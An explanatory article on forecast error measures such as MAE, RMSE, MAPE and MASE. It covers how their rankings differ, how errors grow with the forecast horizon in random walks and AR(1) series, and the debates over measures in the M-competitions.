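# Why no single error measure summarises a forecasting model, and how MAE and RMSE compare across forecast horizons

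## Forecast errors and the main kinds of error measure

A forecasting model uses past data to estimate something not yet known, such as next month's sales of a product or tomorrow's output from a wind farm. To compare models, forecasters take the differences between each model's estimates and what happened, and combine them into one number. The rule for doing this is called an error measure, or error metric. Dozens exist, and habits differ between fields. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review* used measures based on squared errors. In a 2007 survey of businesses that he also lists, 44% of respondents used percentage errors and 9% used squared errors. The choice matters because different measures often rank different models first.

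### Origins, horizons and unseen data

Every forecast has an origin, which is the cutoff for the data the forecaster may use, and a horizon, which is the time from the origin to the outcome being forecast. A forecast issued on Monday for Thursday has a horizon of three days. (Weather forecasters call the horizon lead time.) The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 10 and an outcome of 8 give an error of 2. A positive error means that the forecast was too high. Many forecasters, including Hyndman and Koehler (2006) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, subtract the forecast from the outcome instead. This reverses the sign of every error, which can mislead readers when a measure depends on the sign but makes no difference otherwise.

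A model can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so forecasters hold back the last part of a series and compute errors only there. The simplest test uses one fixed origin. For example, the forecaster stops the data at 31 March, forecasts each day of April, and compares the forecasts with the actual values. With a single series this yields just one error per horizon, and April may have been an odd month. In a 2000 review of such tests, Leonard Tashman called for enough forecasts at every horizon and results that did not depend on one phase of the business cycle. Forecasters usually address both problems with a rolling origin, adding the value for 1 April, forecasting again, adding 2 April, and so on. A hundred origins give a hundred errors at one day ahead and another hundred at two days ahead. Because errors generally grow with the horizon, the forecaster must then decide whether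 to average them across horizons.

The tester also has to keep future information out of the model, which is harder than it sounds. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's value from summary statistics for the whole of today. Nobody can run this model before midnight, so people who work from nine to five would get each forecast only on the day it is for. For them it is a same-day model, and testing it as a next-day model makes it look more accurate than it is.

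### Four measures in the units of the data, or nearly

Call the n errors e₁, e₂, … eₙ. Four formulas cover most of what follows:

- Bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
- Mean squared error: MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE

Bias measures whether forecasts run systematically high or low. Errors of +2 and −2 cancel, so a forecast with zero bias can still be far off every time. MAE, MSE and RMSE ignore the signs and measure the size of the errors. MSE is in squared units, such as squared dollars, so most people take its square root, RMSE. RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same errors, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size.

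*Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives an example in which bias, MAE and RMSE produce different rankings of two forecasts. Sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11. It has no bias, and its MAE and RMSE are both 1. The other follows the alternation but is 0.5 too low every month. Its bias is −0.5, yet it is more accurate, with an MAE and RMSE of 0.5. If sales in one month change from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the biased forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but its MSE is now higher (11.25 against 9), and so is its RMSE. Whether this reversal under RMSE is a fault depends on whether the 20 was a recording mistake or real demand that emptied the warehouse.

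### Why the median wins on MAE and the mean on RMSE

RMSE gives more weight to large errors than MAE does. The forecast with the lowest expected RMSE can also differ from the one with the lowest expected MAE, even when the forecaster knows the exact probability of each outcome.

Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 equally often, and a forecaster must predict the same number every time.

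| Constant forecast | Bias | MAE | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the median) | −2 | 2.0 | 4.05 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.2 | 3.66 |
| 2 (the mean) | 0 | 2.8 | 3.52 |

Raising the forecast slightly above 0 reduces the error for the two outcomes above it but increases it by the same amount for each of the three outcomes at 0, so MAE rises. In general, MAE is lowest at the median, the point with as many outcomes above as below. The best forecast under MAE would still be 0 if the 9 were 900, because the median would not change.

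With squared errors, distance does count. The MSE of a constant forecast equals the variance of the outcomes plus the square of the forecast's distance from their mean. Here the mean is 2 and the variance is 12.4, so forecasting 2 gives an MSE of 12.4, forecasting 1 gives 13.4 and forecasting 0 gives 16.4. The MSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean, and so is the RMSE, because taking the square root doesn't change which forecast has the smallest error.

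For a symmetric distribution the mean and the median coincide, so it doesn't matter which one a forecaster reports. It does matter for the many real quantities whose distributions are skewed. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and scored three forecasters on it. The "statistician" knew the process exactly and forecast the true mean each day, while the "optimist" always forecast 5 and the "pessimist" always 0.05. The statistician had a much lower mean squared error than the pessimist, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, with a constant forecast that used no information. The statistician did worse on MAE because she forecast the mean, whereas the median minimises expected absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median, which is 0.455 times the mean in this process, gets an MAE of 0.86.

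Slow-selling products are an extreme case of this. If a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.6 units, the shop sells none on more than half of all days. The median is therefore 0, and a flat forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE. *Error measures* notes that such a forecast is useless for deciding how much to stock.

Some published comparisons are also unfair because MAE favours forecasts of the median, while models trained to minimise squared error forecast the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that rank models by MAE after training only the proposed model to minimise absolute error and every competitor to minimise squared error. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) follows Gneiting in recommending that the organiser of a forecasting exercise either announce one measure in advance or ask for a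 named feature, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that fits.

There is evidence that the mismatch matters less in practice than the theory suggests, at least over many series. Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), cited by Hewamalage and colleagues, found that in large samples a wide variety of measures agreed on the consistently best methods, and that training on one measure and testing on another hardly affected the final accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher averaging over thousands of varied series, but much less so for someone choosing a model for one warehouse full of slow sellers, where skew is the main problem.

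### Kilograms and tonnes

Bias, MAE, MSE and RMSE all depend on the scale of the data. If a flour mill's delivery forecasts have an MAE of 50 kilograms, the same forecasts have an MAE of 0.05 tonnes. The change of units divides the MAE by a thousand and the MSE by a million. Changing units doesn't affect the ranking of models that forecast the same series in the same units, because it changes all their scores by the same factor.

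When a model forecasts several series of different sizes, the average of their MAEs mostly reflects the series with the largest numbers. Suppose model X has an MAE of 100 kg on a bulk product and 2 kg on a minor one, while model Y has 90 kg and 8 kg. Y has the lower average, 49 against 51, although it is four times worse on the minor product and only slightly better on the bulk one. Recording the bulk product in tonnes changes the averages to 1.05 for X and 4.045 for Y, so X then has the lower average.

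*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, an early contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Chatfield found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect.

### Taking the units out

To compare errors across series, forecasters divide the error by something in the same units. The divisor determines which family a measure belongs to, and each family fails in a different way.

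Percentage measures divide by the outcome itself. The best known is the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = 100 × the average of |error| / |outcome|

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the outcome, so it is undefined if any outcome is zero. Some software skips those periods, so for a day without sales it treats a forecast of 100 the same as a forecast of 1,000. Percentage errors also make no sense on scales without a meaningful zero, such as temperature in Celsius. Even where MAPE can be calculated, it favours low forecasts, because an error counts for more when the outcome is small. *Error measures* shows this with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 3 lowers it to 61%, and forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%.

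So the best forecast under MAPE differs from both the mean and the median. For one skewed distribution with a mean of 2, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the best forecasts as 2 under MSE, 1.678 under MAE and 0.693 under MAPE. The commentary also points out a difficulty for planners, which is that medians, unlike means, generally don't add up across products. If two such products have best MSE forecasts of 2 each, the best MSE forecast for their total is 4. Their MAE forecasts sum to 3.356, but the best MAE forecast for the total is 3.672 if the products sell independently.

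Scaled errors divide by the typical error of a simple forecast on the past data of the same series. The usual simple forecast is the naive one, also called persistence, which repeats the last observed value. Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = MAE / the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the past data

Here yₜ is the observation at time t, so the divisor is the MAE of the one-step-ahead naive forecast. The divisor is zero only if all past values are the same, so a single zero in the series is not a problem. For seasonal data, the divisor can instead be the MAE of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of Google's TimesFM-3 model with classical methods, uses the seasonal divisor for its seasonal series and the one-step divisor for the rest.

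MASE typically misleads when the forecasts being scored and the forecasts in its divisor have different horizons. The scored forecasts may be for a year ahead, while those in the divisor are always for one step (or one season) ahead, so good models can score well above 1. *Error measures* cites a tourism forecasting study with MASEs of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly and 2.28 on yearly. These scores show only that the models' forecasting task was harder than the one in the divisor, not that the models were less accurate than simple repetition.

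A squared version, RMSSE, divides RMSE by the RMSE of the naive forecast. Using the wrong divisor can decide a result. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) describes a first analysis in which a rule for choosing between forecasting methods appeared to do substantially worse than doing nothing, with an apparently overwhelming test statistic. That analysis had divided the rule's error by the naive forecast's MAE, but the other methods' errors by the naive forecast's RMSE. Because MAE is smaller than RMSE, the rule's score was too high by a constant factor. That factor accounted for the entire effect, and the corrected analysis reversed the finding.

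Relative errors compare the model with a reference forecast period by period:

MRAE = the average of |model's error| / |reference forecast's error|

Dividing each of the model's errors by the reference forecast's error fails whenever the reference is exactly right. The naive forecast is exactly right whenever two consecutive values are equal, which Hyndman and Koehler call very common in real data. Dividing the model's MAE by the reference's MAE over the whole test period mostly avoids the problem, though the model will still look terrible on any series where the reference does extremely well.

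A skill score turns such a ratio of averages around, to give the share of the reference's error that the model removes:

Skill = 1 − (model's error / reference forecast's error)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than the reference, and negative for a worse one. If the model's MSE is 8 and the naive forecast's is 10, the skill is 0.2. Computed from RMSE, the skill of the same forecasts is about 0.11. If the reference is instead the mean forecast, which always gives the long-run average and which weather forecasters call climatology, and its MSE on this series is 16, the same model's skill on MSE is 0.5. A skill score means very little unless its reference is stated, and an author can get a high one by choosing a weak reference.

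After removing the units from the errors, a forecaster still has to combine them across series. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) describes the two common methods. The first averages the scaled scores, but the right scaling factor is "not obvious". The second ranks the models on each series and averages the ranks, which needs no scaling factor but discards the size of the differences between models. The two methods sometimes select different models.

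A single error score can depend on whether the measure targets the mean or the median, the divisor, the reference forecast, and how the errors were averaged over series and horizons. Given only the score, readers may not be able to tell which choices were made or whether another reasonable choice would have ranked a different model first.

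## How MAE and RMSE change with the forecast horizon

Both MAE and RMSE usually rise as a forecast looks further ahead, because more can happen between the origin and the outcome. How fast they rise, and whether they ever stop, depends largely on the series. The arithmetic is easiest for two simple kinds of series, one that wanders without limit and one that keeps returning to its average. (The worked figures below are own calculations from the formulas beside them, except where a source is named.)

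### Random walks

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Suppose the steps are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Future steps are as likely to go up as down, so the best forecast at every horizon is the naive one. Its error at horizon h is the sum of the h steps it missed, with the sign reversed. The variances of independent steps add up, which gives an error variance of hs² and therefore

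RMSE(h) = s√h

The average absolute value of a normal error with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.80. So

MAE(h) = √(2/π) × s√h ≈ 0.80 s√h

With s = 1, the RMSE is 1 one step ahead, 2 at four steps and 3.46 at twelve. The MAE at the same horizons is 0.80, 1.60 and 2.76.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no method can really predict a random walk better than the naive forecast does. If a model appears to do so, the result is luck, which a large enough dataset should reveal. They list stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to random walks. A model of one of these series may have an RMSE three and a half times as large at twelve steps ahead as at one and still be about as good as possible.

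### When MAE and RMSE grow at different rates

If forecast errors are normal and unbiased at every horizon, MAE stays at 0.80 times RMSE, so plotting either one shows the same pattern across horizons. The ratio changes when the shape of the error distribution varies with the horizon.

Suppose a posted price stays the same in nine months out of ten and otherwise moves up or down by £1. One month ahead, the naive forecast is usually exactly right, with an MAE of £0.10, an RMSE of £0.32 and a ratio of MAE to RMSE of 0.32. Twelve months ahead, the price may have moved several times, and the MAE is £0.77, the RMSE £1.10 and the ratio 0.71. The MAE has grown almost eightfold and the RMSE only three and a half times. The ratio moves towards 0.80, its value for a normal distribution, because the sum of independent steps gets closer to normal as their number grows, even when the single steps are far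 from normal.

The ratio of MAE to RMSE can also fall as the horizon grows. One week ahead, forecasts of a port's weekly traffic might have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Eight weeks ahead, the standard deviation might be 2 for nine forecasts in ten and 10 for the rest, where a strike has intervened. The RMSE is then 3.69 and the MAE 2.23, so the ratio has fallen from 0.80 to 0.61. RMSE grows faster than MAE because the large errors in the strike cases dominate it.

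Bias raises the ratio of MAE to RMSE. If a series rises by a fixed amount each step and the forecaster uses the naive forecast, the bias grows in proportion to the horizon h, while the random part of the error grows only in proportion to √h. Eventually nearly all the errors have the same sign and a similar size, and the ratio approaches 1.

### Series that return to their mean

Many series don't wander off. An unusually warm week says something about the next few days and almost nothing about the same month next year. The simplest model of this behaviour is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the mean, and a new random shock is added. With a fraction of 0.9, a mean of zero and shocks with a standard deviation of 1:

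yₜ₊₁ = 0.9yₜ + shock

The long-run variance V stays the same from one step to the next, so V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 5.26 and a standard deviation of 2.29. The mean forecast is always zero here, so its RMSE is 2.29 at every horizon.

The best forecast at horizon h is 0.9ʰyₜ. It misses only the shocks that arrive after the origin, and each of those fades by a factor of 0.9 per step, or 0.81 in terms of variance:

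Error variance of the best forecast = 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81ʰ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.81ʰ) / 0.19

The naive forecast's error is the difference between two values of the series, h steps apart. Each has variance V, and the correlation between them is 0.9ʰ, so:

Error variance of the naive forecast = 2V(1 − 0.9ʰ)

| Horizon | RMSE, best forecast | RMSE, naive forecast | RMSE, mean forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
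| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.29 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 2.75 | 2.29 |
| Very long | 2.29 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

The naive forecast is nearly perfect one step ahead, but the mean forecast is more accurate from h = 7. If the shocks are normal, every MAE is 0.80 times the corresponding RMSE in the table, so both measures rank the three forecasts in the same order.

Errors in real weather forecasts follow a similar curve, growing fastest at the start and then levelling off, according to *Forecast Error Growth*, a page in the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The time scale varies greatly between systems. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* studies the slow overturning of the Atlantic in a climate simulation. The naive forecast's squared error reaches half of the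 long-run variance after 4.4 years and three quarters after 5.6. The best forecast, which also uses the current rate of change, takes 7.2 and 9.7 years to reach the same levels.

### Why the naive forecast ends up at twice the variance

The naive forecast's limit of 3.24 is √2 times the mean forecast's 2.29. This factor has nothing to do with the choice of 0.9, and it doesn't need an AR(1) either. For any series with a stable mean and variance, write ρ for the correlation between values h steps apart. Then:

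MSE of the mean forecast = V

MSE of the naive forecast = V + V − 2ρV = 2V(1 − ρ)

When ρ has fallen to zero, the naive forecast's MSE is 2V, twice that of the mean forecast, and its RMSE is √2 times as high. The mean forecast's error is the outcome's distance from the average. The naive forecast's error also includes its own distance from the average, which by then is uncorrelated with the outcome. The two forecasts have the same MSE when ρ is one half, and in the example above 0.9ʰ first drops below one half at h = 7.

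ECMWF (2015) also shows that the RMSE of a weather model rises to at most 41% above that of the mean forecast, and that the two are equal at a correlation of 50%. For this reason, *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) counts a forecast as useful only if its RMSE is lower than that of both the naive and the mean forecast.

At long range, a sophisticated weather model ends up with the same error as a forecast that just repeats the last observation. The model computes a single possible course of the weather, and its storms are as strong as real storms but in the wrong places. Suppose the model is perfect, and let v be the variance of the outcome given everything known at the origin. The model's trajectory and the actual outcome are then two independent random draws from the same distribution, so the forecast has an MSE of 2v. If the forecaster instead averages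 many runs started from slightly different conditions, the result approaches the mean of the distribution, which has an MSE of v.

With N runs, the MSE is v(1 + 1/N), so ten runs bring the RMSE to within 5% of its minimum and fifty bring it to within 1%.

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, credit this result to a 1974 paper by Leith. In the year to June 2024, ECMWF found that the average of its runs was as good nine days ahead as a single run seven days ahead, judged by the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. Averages of different climate models also usually beat most of the individual models on MSE, and Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, shows that this could be a mathematical result.

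A forecaster who knows the AR(1) process exactly but reports one simulated future with random shocks has an RMSE of 2.45 at h = 4 and 3.11 at h = 12. The naive forecast has a lower RMSE at both horizons.

Forecasting with a random draw instead of the median increases MAE by a factor that depends on the shape of the outcome distribution. The factor is 1.41 for a normal distribution, the same as for RMSE. It is 1.33 for a uniform distribution, which has no tails, and 1.5 for a double exponential, which has heavy tails.

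A forecaster with only one trajectory can still lower its RMSE by shrinking it towards the mean. ECMWF shows that the best shrinkage factor for a forecast with realistic variability is its correlation with the outcome. In the AR(1), this factor is 0.9ʰ. The smoothed forecast has a lower RMSE but looks less like any real sequence of events, which matters when comparing weather models.

### Which comparisons are valid

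The safest comparison is between two models on the same series, at the same horizon, from the same origins. The units and difficulty are then the same, so a lower MAE or RMSE means a more accurate forecast by that measure. As the horizon grows, it becomes harder to tell whether the difference could be due to chance. Two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven of their twelve months, and on a random walk the correlation between their naive errors is 11/12, or 0.92. A hundred monthly origins contain only about eight twelve-month periods that don't overlap, so a test that treats the hundred errors as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in the difference.

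Comparing one model with itself across horizons is a valid way to show how large its errors are, but it is little help in judging whether the model is any good. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) compares forecasts of American GDP growth in the same quarter, made one, two and four quarters ahead by professional forecasters in a survey and by the Federal Reserve's staff. In every comparison, the forecast made later had the lower average loss. This is to be expected, since the later forecaster has all the earlier information and more.

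Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, separates forecastability (how much the past reveals about the future) from competence (how well a model uses it). He estimated forecastability for almost all of the 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition before fitting any model. His measure captures any statistical dependence between a value and the value h months later. Its median fell by 51% to 61% between one and eighteen months ahead, depending on the kind of data. A model's error may therefore increase over that range only because the series becomes harder to forecast.

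An error that falls at longer horizons is more suspicious. The expected MSE of the best possible forecast can't decrease as the horizon lengthens, a result that *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) credits to Patton and Timmermann and extends to other kinds of forecast. If a model's errors are systematically smaller at six months than at three, something is wrong with the three-month forecasts. The forecaster may have used a different model for them or left out a useful variable.

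This argument applies to the best forecast, and simple forecasts can break the pattern without indicating a problem. The naive forecast of monthly toy sales is often better at twelve months than at six, because this December resembles last December. Catt's measure also has a small peak near twelve months in every category. The time of day can also break the pattern, as when a solar forecast issued every day at noon is most accurate twelve hours ahead, when it is dark.

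Raw errors are least safe to compare across different series, even when the units match. ECMWF notes that the RMSE of forecasts in the middle latitudes peaks in winter, when the weather varies most, and is lowest in summer. A lower RMSE in summer than in winter therefore doesn't mean the model has improved. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, argue that it makes little sense to compare forecasts directly if the location, climate, time step or horizon differs.

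Scaling the errors doesn't entirely remove the problem. Catt sorted the M4 series into ten groups by forecastability. From the least to the most forecastable group, the median MASE of exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, fell from 0.73 to 0.52, while that of the seasonal naive forecast rose from 0.84 to 1.24. This is because the divisor in MASE was the seasonal naive forecast's own past error, which is small on series with strong, regular seasons.

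### What happens when a score pools the horizons

Many published tables give one MAE or RMSE for a whole range of horizons, such as the next twelve months. Forecasters usually calculate it by pooling all the errors and weighting them equally, but the larger errors at long horizons contribute more to the result.

For a naive forecast of a random walk, the expected squared error is proportional to the horizon. The numbers 1 to 12 add up to 78, and 7 to 12 add up to 57, so horizons 7 to 12 account for 73% of the squared error over the first 12 horizons, while the first horizon accounts for about 1%. The expected absolute error is proportional to the square root of the horizon, so horizons 7 to 12 account for 63% of the absolute error and the first horizon for about 3%.

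To compare the naive forecast with a new model, we assume that the series has some short-term pattern, since no model can really beat the naive forecast on a true random walk. We also assume that the naive errors still grow in the same way. The new model's errors are 20% smaller than the naive errors at horizons 1 to 6 and 8% larger at horizons 7 to 12.

Pooled MSE = (0.80² × 21 + 1.08² × 57) / 78 = 1.025 times the naive forecast's

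Pooled MAE = (0.80 × 10.83 + 1.08 × 18.42) / 29.25 = 0.976 times the naive forecast's

The numbers 10.83 and 18.42 are the sums of the square roots of the integers 1 to 6 and 7 to 12. The new model is 2.5% worse on pooled MSE and 2.4% better on pooled MAE. At any single horizon the same forecast is better on both measures, so the pooled results differ entirely because of the weights that pooling gives to the horizons.

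Forecasters can calculate "the RMSE over twelve horizons" in two ways, and they often don't say which they used. If they average all the squared errors and then take the root, the new model is 1.2% worse. If they calculate an RMSE for each horizon and average the twelve, the new model is 2.4% better, because RMSE at each horizon grows with √h, just as MAE does.

Pooling errors across horizons can still be the right choice if a unit of error does the same harm at every horizon. The pooled MAE then measures the average harm, and the larger errors at long horizons should count for more. Most of the pooled score is irrelevant to a user who acts only on next month's forecast.

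### Curves, skill scores and ranks

The most complete remedy is to publish a curve of the MAE or RMSE at each horizon. In the example, the curves would show that the new model has lower error up to h = 6 and higher error afterwards. Curves also show how much later one forecast reaches a given error than another, as in ECMWF's finding that averaging its runs gains about two days. However, curves don't give a single winner, and with twelve horizons there are twelve chances for one model to look better by luck.

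Some statistical tests compare two forecasts across all horizons at once. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) averages the difference in loss between two methods over eight horizons and tests whether that average is zero. The test needs a forecast at all eight horizons for every year, which cut the sample to 33 years. A gain at one horizon can also cancel a loss at another. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) instead searches all months and horizons for any stretch in which one forecast beats the other, and adjusts for the size of the search. A positive result shows only that the forecast was better somewhere, which is a much weaker claim than being better on average.

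Another remedy is to compute a skill score at each horizon, dividing by the reference forecast's error at the same horizon. This takes out the growth in difficulty, but the choice of reference can change the shape of the curve completely. In the AR(1) example, the skill of the best possible forecast, measured on MSE, looks like this:

| Horizon | Skill against the naive forecast | Skill against the mean forecast |
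| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The forecast is the best possible one at every horizon. Its skill relative to the naive forecast seems to improve at longer horizons, because the naive forecast gets worse faster, while its skill relative to the mean forecast seems to fall sharply. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) describes a horizon in solar forecasting beyond which a persistence forecast makes little sense as the reference, because the mean is better.

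A fairer reference combines the two. Voyant and colleagues give the formula:

Blend = ρ × last value + (1 − ρ) × mean

Here ρ is again the correlation at the given horizon. The blend's MSE is V(1 − ρ²), which is never higher than that of the mean forecast or the naive forecast. In the AR(1) the blend is the best forecast, so any model's skill against it is at most zero. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, wrote that meteorologists had known about this advantage for about thirty years but had mostly ignored it when choosing a reference. He expected many published skill scores to fall if the blend were used as the reference. A blend of this kind has since become a standard reference in wind-power forecasting.

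MASE doesn't correct for the growth in error with the forecast horizon, because it usually divides by the naive forecast's past one-step error at every horizon. On a random walk, the naive forecast has a MASE of about 3.46 at h = 12, and of 2.44 averaged over horizons 1 to 12. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this makes scores from datasets with different horizons incomparable. Dividing by the naive forecast's past error at the same horizon fixes this problem, though they add that it can be complicated to implement and may be harder to interpret.

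Averaging skill scores over the horizons gives a single number again, but it weights the horizons differently from pooling. For the new model in the pooling example, the average skill on MAE or RMSE is 0.06, so it now looks 6% better than the naive forecast. A 20% gain at h = 1, where the errors are small, counts as much as a 20% gain at h = 12.

The third remedy is to rank the models at each horizon and add up the ranks. This stops a single horizon from dominating the total but, as with ranks across series, discards the size of each win. In the pooling example, each forecast wins six horizons, so they tie, although the new model won by 20% and lost by 8%. Ranks also depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B at two horizons out of three, for a rank sum of 4 against 5. Two weak models are then added, which come last at the first two horizons but land between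 B and A at the third, where A drops to fourth place. A's rank sum rises to 6 and B now wins with 5, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

*Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a course at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which students submitted forecasts every Wednesday from October 2021 to February 2022. They forecast the return on the German stock index, the temperature and the wind speed, each at five horizons, making 15 categories. They gave five quantiles of each distribution rather than one number, so the score was neither MAE nor RMSE, though for the middle quantile it is the absolute error. The organisers ranked the participants in each category and averaged the ranks, because raw scores were in different units and would tend to be higher at longer horizons.

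They then tried two alternatives, summing skill scores over the 15 categories and summing the raw scores. The correlation between any two of the three rankings was at least 98.4%. The raw sum has the clearest theoretical justification, since it gives participants no reason to misreport their beliefs. However, the participant who came second on ranks came first on raw scores.

So the method mattered little for the field as a whole, but agreement may not be as close elsewhere. The horizons were close together. From one day ahead to seven, the width of the benchmark's 95% interval for the stock index only about doubled, from 5.1 to 10.9, whereas the errors in the pooling example grow three and a half times. The 21 forecasters in the ranking also differed a lot in accuracy, and anyone who skipped a target got a score slightly worse than the worst participant's, which put them near the bottom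 under any method. Changing the method does not reorder forecasters who are that far apart, but it may reorder the top two if their scores are close.

Chance mattered at least as much for first place. When Bracher and colleagues resampled the weeks of the contest 10,000 times, using the same ranking method, the actual winner came first in 48.5% of the resamples and the runner-up in 31.8%.

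## The M-competitions and the search for one standard measure

The M-competitions are forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982. They compare methods on hundreds or thousands of series from companies, industries and national statistics. The organisers had to combine errors measured in tonnes, dollars and people into one ranking, and researchers have argued about how to do so ever since.

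### A thousand series and five measures

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes the first contest. Seven experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly). The organisers held back the last six years, eight quarters or 18 months of each series, and every method forecast that whole period from a single origin. The methods ranged from the naive forecast, the simplest, to the Box-Jenkins procedure, the most laborious, in which an analyst studied graphs of each series and chose a model by hand. This took more than an hour per series on average, so the organisers let its expert forecast a sample of 111.

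The organisers reported five measures: MAPE, MSE, the median of the absolute percentage errors, each method's average rank, and the percentage of forecasts on which one method beat another. How well a method did depended on the measure, sometimes considerably. The organisers left out the few series that had a MAPE above 1,000%.

Even average rank, which ignores units, involves an implicit choice of weights. Exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past values, with smaller weights on older values, and Holt's version adds a trend. Holt's version ranked 1.04 places better than the plain version on yearly series and 0.15 places worse on monthly series. Over all the data it ranked 0.01 places worse, an apparent tie. But each forecast counted once, and a monthly series had 18 forecasts while a yearly one had six, so monthly series made up 62% of the collection but 80% of the forecasts.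 Counting each series once would have put Holt's version ahead by about 0.15 places.

Makridakis and colleagues wrote that looking for the best forecasting method was like looking for the best car, since buyers have different needs. Others still wanted a winner, and in 1986 the statistician Arnold Zellner wrote that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate in the contest because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield then showed that this ranking depended on five of the 1,001 series.

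### Putting the measures to the test

In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy used data from the same contest to compare six error measures. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series and divided each set into five subsamples of about 20. The measures included RMSE, MAPE, the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) and Percent Better, which is the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast.

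The other two use the same ratios as MRAE, with the naive forecast as the reference. MdRAE is the median of these ratios over the series. GMRAE is their geometric mean, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. Because the naive forecast is sometimes almost exactly right, Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios above 10 with 10 and ratios below 0.01 with 0.01.

They mainly tested reliability, meaning whether a measure ranked forecasting methods in the same order in every subsample. They ranked 11 methods (13 on quarterly data) and compared the orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They also calculated how many annual series each measure would need to match the statistical significance that Percent Better reached with 18 series. Finally, they averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus and correlated each measure's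 ranking with it.

| Measure | Reliability | Series needed | Correlation with consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 |

For quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead, the reliability of RMSE was −0.13, so a method's rank in one subsample did not help predict its rank in another. This is probably because RMSE mostly reflects the one or two series with the largest values, which differ between subsamples.

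Reliability alone is not enough to recommend a measure, since a rule that ranked methods alphabetically would be perfectly reliable. Percent Better is reliable partly because it ignores the size of the errors, and it agrees less well with the consensus. But the consensus itself depends on which measures are included. RMSE is the only one of the six that depends on the units of the data and the only one that squares errors, so some of its low score may come from being compared with measures unlike it.

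Armstrong and Collopy also used their own judgement to rate the measures on protection against outliers, sensitivity to small changes in a model, and relationship to decisions. They rated RMSE good on sensitivity and relationship to decisions, but poor on reliability and protection against outliers. No measure was best on every criterion. They recommended GMRAE for tuning a model, MdRAE for choosing between methods when there are few series, and MdAPE when there are many. They advised against using RMSE to compare accuracy across series. For a single series, they thought the measure should depend on the decision.

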